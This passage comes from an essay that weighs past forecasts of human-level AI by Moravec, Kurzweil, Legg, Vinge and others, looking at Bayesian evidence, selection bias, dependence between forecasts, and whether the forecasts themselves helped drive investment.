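| Moravec, 1998 | 2040 | 42 | 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 30 | 2029 |
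| Legg, about 2000 | 2025 | 25 | 2030 |
| Legg, 2009 | 2028 (mean) | 19 | 2039 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 32 | 2050 |

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the rule will have matched Kurzweil's forecast and beaten Moravec's of 1998, but done worse than Moravec's of 1988 and Legg's of 2009. The rule uses no information about computers or brains, so this result would give some reason to doubt that reasoning about hardware made the forecasts more accurate.

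However, the law describes actual forecasts only roughly. The intervals in the table run from 11 to 42 years. Matthew Barnett, who commented on the essay, thought a larger collection of past predictions fitted the law fairly well, given that it was half a joke. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky disagreed, and expected a trend line through the same data to put Cotra's date more than 30 years out. He found a weaker version more acceptable, that forecasts tend to fall "a few decades" away. But he argued that if AI really was a few decades away for the last few decades, those forecasters were right to say so.

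A forecaster who always says "thirty years" would have to keep moving the date later. Moravec did something like this between 1988 and 1998, when his date for humanlike machines stayed forty years ahead. Kurzweil still gave 2029 when it was five years away, and Legg's date has barely changed since 2009. A habit of saying "thirty years" may explain how Kurzweil first chose his date, but it can't explain why he kept it. However, keeping a date isn't evidence that the original reasoning was good, since a stubborn forecaster would keep it too.

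### What a match would be worth

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2028, and that someone in 1998 had named a year within five years of that, from 2023 to 2033. How much should this raise anyone's confidence in the forecaster's method? By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if the method is useful) / (chance of a match if it is useless)

Assume that a useful method would produce a match half the time, because even a good method leaves a lot of uncertainty. Assume also that the method had a 20% chance of being useful to begin with, which is odds of 1 to 4. The answer then depends on how people with useless methods choose their dates:

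| How people with useless methods choose | Their chance of a match | Chance that the method is useful, after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the next 200 years | 5.5% | 69% |
| Any year from 15 to 45 years ahead | 35% | 26% |
| Any year from 25 to 35 years ahead | 100% | 11% |

In the middle row, which seems closest to how people really forecast, the match raises the probability only from 20% to 26%. In the last row, the match counts slightly against the method, because people who follow the convention would always be right and users of the method would be right only half the time. A miss would also be weak evidence, lowering the probability from 20% to 16% under the middle row's assumptions.

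Karnofsky thought a good match for Moravec's forecast should count as a "noticeable update" toward the view that the reasoning was valid. He was comparing Moravec with people who considered AI too remote to think about, which fits the first row. Yudkowsky compared him with other futurists, who are nearer to the last two rows. Much of their disagreement comes from this choice of comparison. Other futurists are the better comparison for judging the hardware method, because almost everyone who published a date chose one within their readers' lifetimes.

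### Hardware-based forecasts that failed

A fair count also has to include the misses. One of the clearest is Moravec's 1978 forecast that machines might reach human equivalence in the 1980s.

Yudkowsky read *Mind Children* when he was twelve and became a minor public figure in the subject as a teenager. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence was 2020, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Neither happened. He once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt at a science fiction convention, but that year was more a goal than a forecast. People were dying in the meantime, so he wanted to build AI before the date implied by the hardware estimate. He now thinks the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know."

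Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, told a TED audience in 2009 that his team could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and no one had simulated a human brain by 2019. Hardware alone would have prevented it, since by Bostrom's calculation, simulating a whole brain in that much detail needs more than 100 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2019. Simulating a brain is a different goal from human-level AI, and Markram's promise depended on neuroscience as well as on computers. His forecast is still relevant because he expected growing computing power to make the simulation possible.

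Hardware-based forecasts can also miss by being too late. Yudkowsky recalls an argument from about 2006 that AI was not coming any time soon, based on an estimate that all animal brains over the course of evolution had performed roughly 10^43 operations. Such a forecast would look bad if human-level AI arrived within the next few years.

Vinge's forecast is harder to classify. It counts as hardware-based because he based his date "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. But he was predicting intelligence beyond the human level, and he allowed for other routes to it, including computer networks becoming intelligent, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. The thirty years in his headline ended in 2023, but his range runs to 2030. In notes added in 2003 and reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still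 considered that range reasonable. The forecast is therefore still open, although most of the range has passed without the event. A 25-year range is also easier to hit than a single date.

Vinge expected writing the software to be tricky, with many false starts, in which case AI would need hardware "substantially more powerful" than a brain. In the later notes he called software the strongest argument against his forecast. He half-seriously proposed a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, each tenfold gain in computing power would add the same small amount of effectiveness, and faster machines might never be enough for human-level AI.

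### Forgotten forecasts

Nobody knows how many hardware-based forecasts people made and then forgot. If ten people each named a year at random between 2000 and 2050, the chance that at least one would land within two years of 2028 is 64%. With twenty people, it is 87%. Readers who remember only the close guesses will conclude that someone had a good method.

This objection applies only weakly to Moravec and Kurzweil. Their books were already among the best known on the subject in 1999, long before anyone could check the dates they predicted, so people did not select them for being right. Bostrom's article also became well known early.

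Legg's forecast is more exposed to selection bias. In 2009 he was a researcher with a blog, and fewer people would now look up his old predictions if he had not later co-founded DeepMind. But the forecast is well documented, since he reviewed it publicly every year and Gwern entered Legg's supercomputer prediction on a website that tracks forecasts.

Legg also described a reason why the surviving record may be unrepresentative. In a reply to a reader of *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that most of the researchers he knew who were working toward human-level AI had almost no presence on the internet and left the subject out of their papers for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. Some of them presumably had forecasts of their own. Their silence could bias the record in either direction, since a cautious researcher might have kept quiet about an early date or not thought a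 late one worth announcing.

Hindsight adds another kind of selection by letting people choose how to score a forecast. For example, the year home computers reached Moravec's target depends on which numerical precision counts. Yudkowsky predicted that by 2040 somebody would claim that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that no one in 2020 could know which trend they would pick. In the comments, a reader suggested that Moravec's timeline was prescient if one counted all the separate tasks computers could learn. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of steady improvement helps only if someone can say where on it human-level AI lies.

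In this debate, the people with better arguments about how AI works did not always give more accurate dates. Yudkowsky rejected the hardware calculation completely but still ended up close to Kurzweil's date, which shows how little a shared date means. According to *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten that events had usually supported Cotra where her contemporaries challenged her assumptions, but that her date had been too late.

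### Who got what from whom

Several matching forecasts would be much stronger evidence than one if the forecasters had worked separately. Under the assumptions in the middle row of the Bayesian example, three independent matches would raise the probability that the method is useful from 20% to 41%. If two of the forecasters had copied the third, the three matches would raise it only to 26%, the same as a single match.

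These forecasts were not independent. Bostrom took the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power from Moravec, and Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend. Vinge also reported on a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in 1992, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was 10 to 40 years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The majority's agreement adds little evidence, because the participants were responding to a figure Moravec had already published.

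Kurzweil's overlap with Moravec on computer prices is less of a problem, since there is only one history of computing to plot. His brain estimate seems independent, because he used a different method. Comparing it with Moravec's was the only check that could have given separate confirmation, but Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times Moravec's.

Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book. He did more than copy Kurzweil's forecast, since his first date was four years earlier and by 2009 he had added his own reading of neuroscience and machine learning. But the closeness of Legg's 2028 to Kurzweil's 2029 is poor evidence that they reached similar dates independently.

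In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Tim Tyler, a writer on the future of AI, pointed out that his 2008 estimate gave the same year as Legg's. He had published it in an essay with the same title as Bostrom's 1998 article. Legg and Tyler belonged to a small group of people who read the same few authors, though each may have thought hard about the question.

Wishful thinking seems a less likely reason for Legg's early date. When Shulman told him that Josh Tenenbaum disagreed, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right."

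### Did the forecasts help to cause the outcome?

Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, less than a year after he named 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AI. At the time, few companies would say they were trying to build it. A person who expects human-level AI within about 15 years has a much better reason to start such a company than one who expects it in a century, and Legg's expectation came partly from Kurzweil. DeepMind's founders also met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil had helped start.

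The forecasts' effects spread beyond DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly because they did not want Google alone to control AI. OpenAI then trained the GPT models. Without Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, some of this might have happened later or with less money.

A forecast of human-level AI can make its own date more accurate by attracting talented founders and investors, even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong. Developers' willingness to spend has driven most of the recent growth in training compute, and people spend more when they believe success is near. If a forecast had this effect, an accurate date would be weaker evidence for its method.

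But belief alone was not enough. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build AI as soon as possible, but it never did. DeepMind started ten years later, when graphics cards had made large neural networks practical. It also had far more money and more machine-learning researchers, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Moravec's view that such efforts make no progress until the hardware is powerful enough.

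Other important steps had little to do with anyone's forecast. AlexNet came from a university group that had worked on neural networks for decades, and Google researchers designed the transformer while working on machine translation. Graphics cards became fast because people wanted better video games. The forecasts probably brought some of the investment forward, but nobody can say whether by months or by years.
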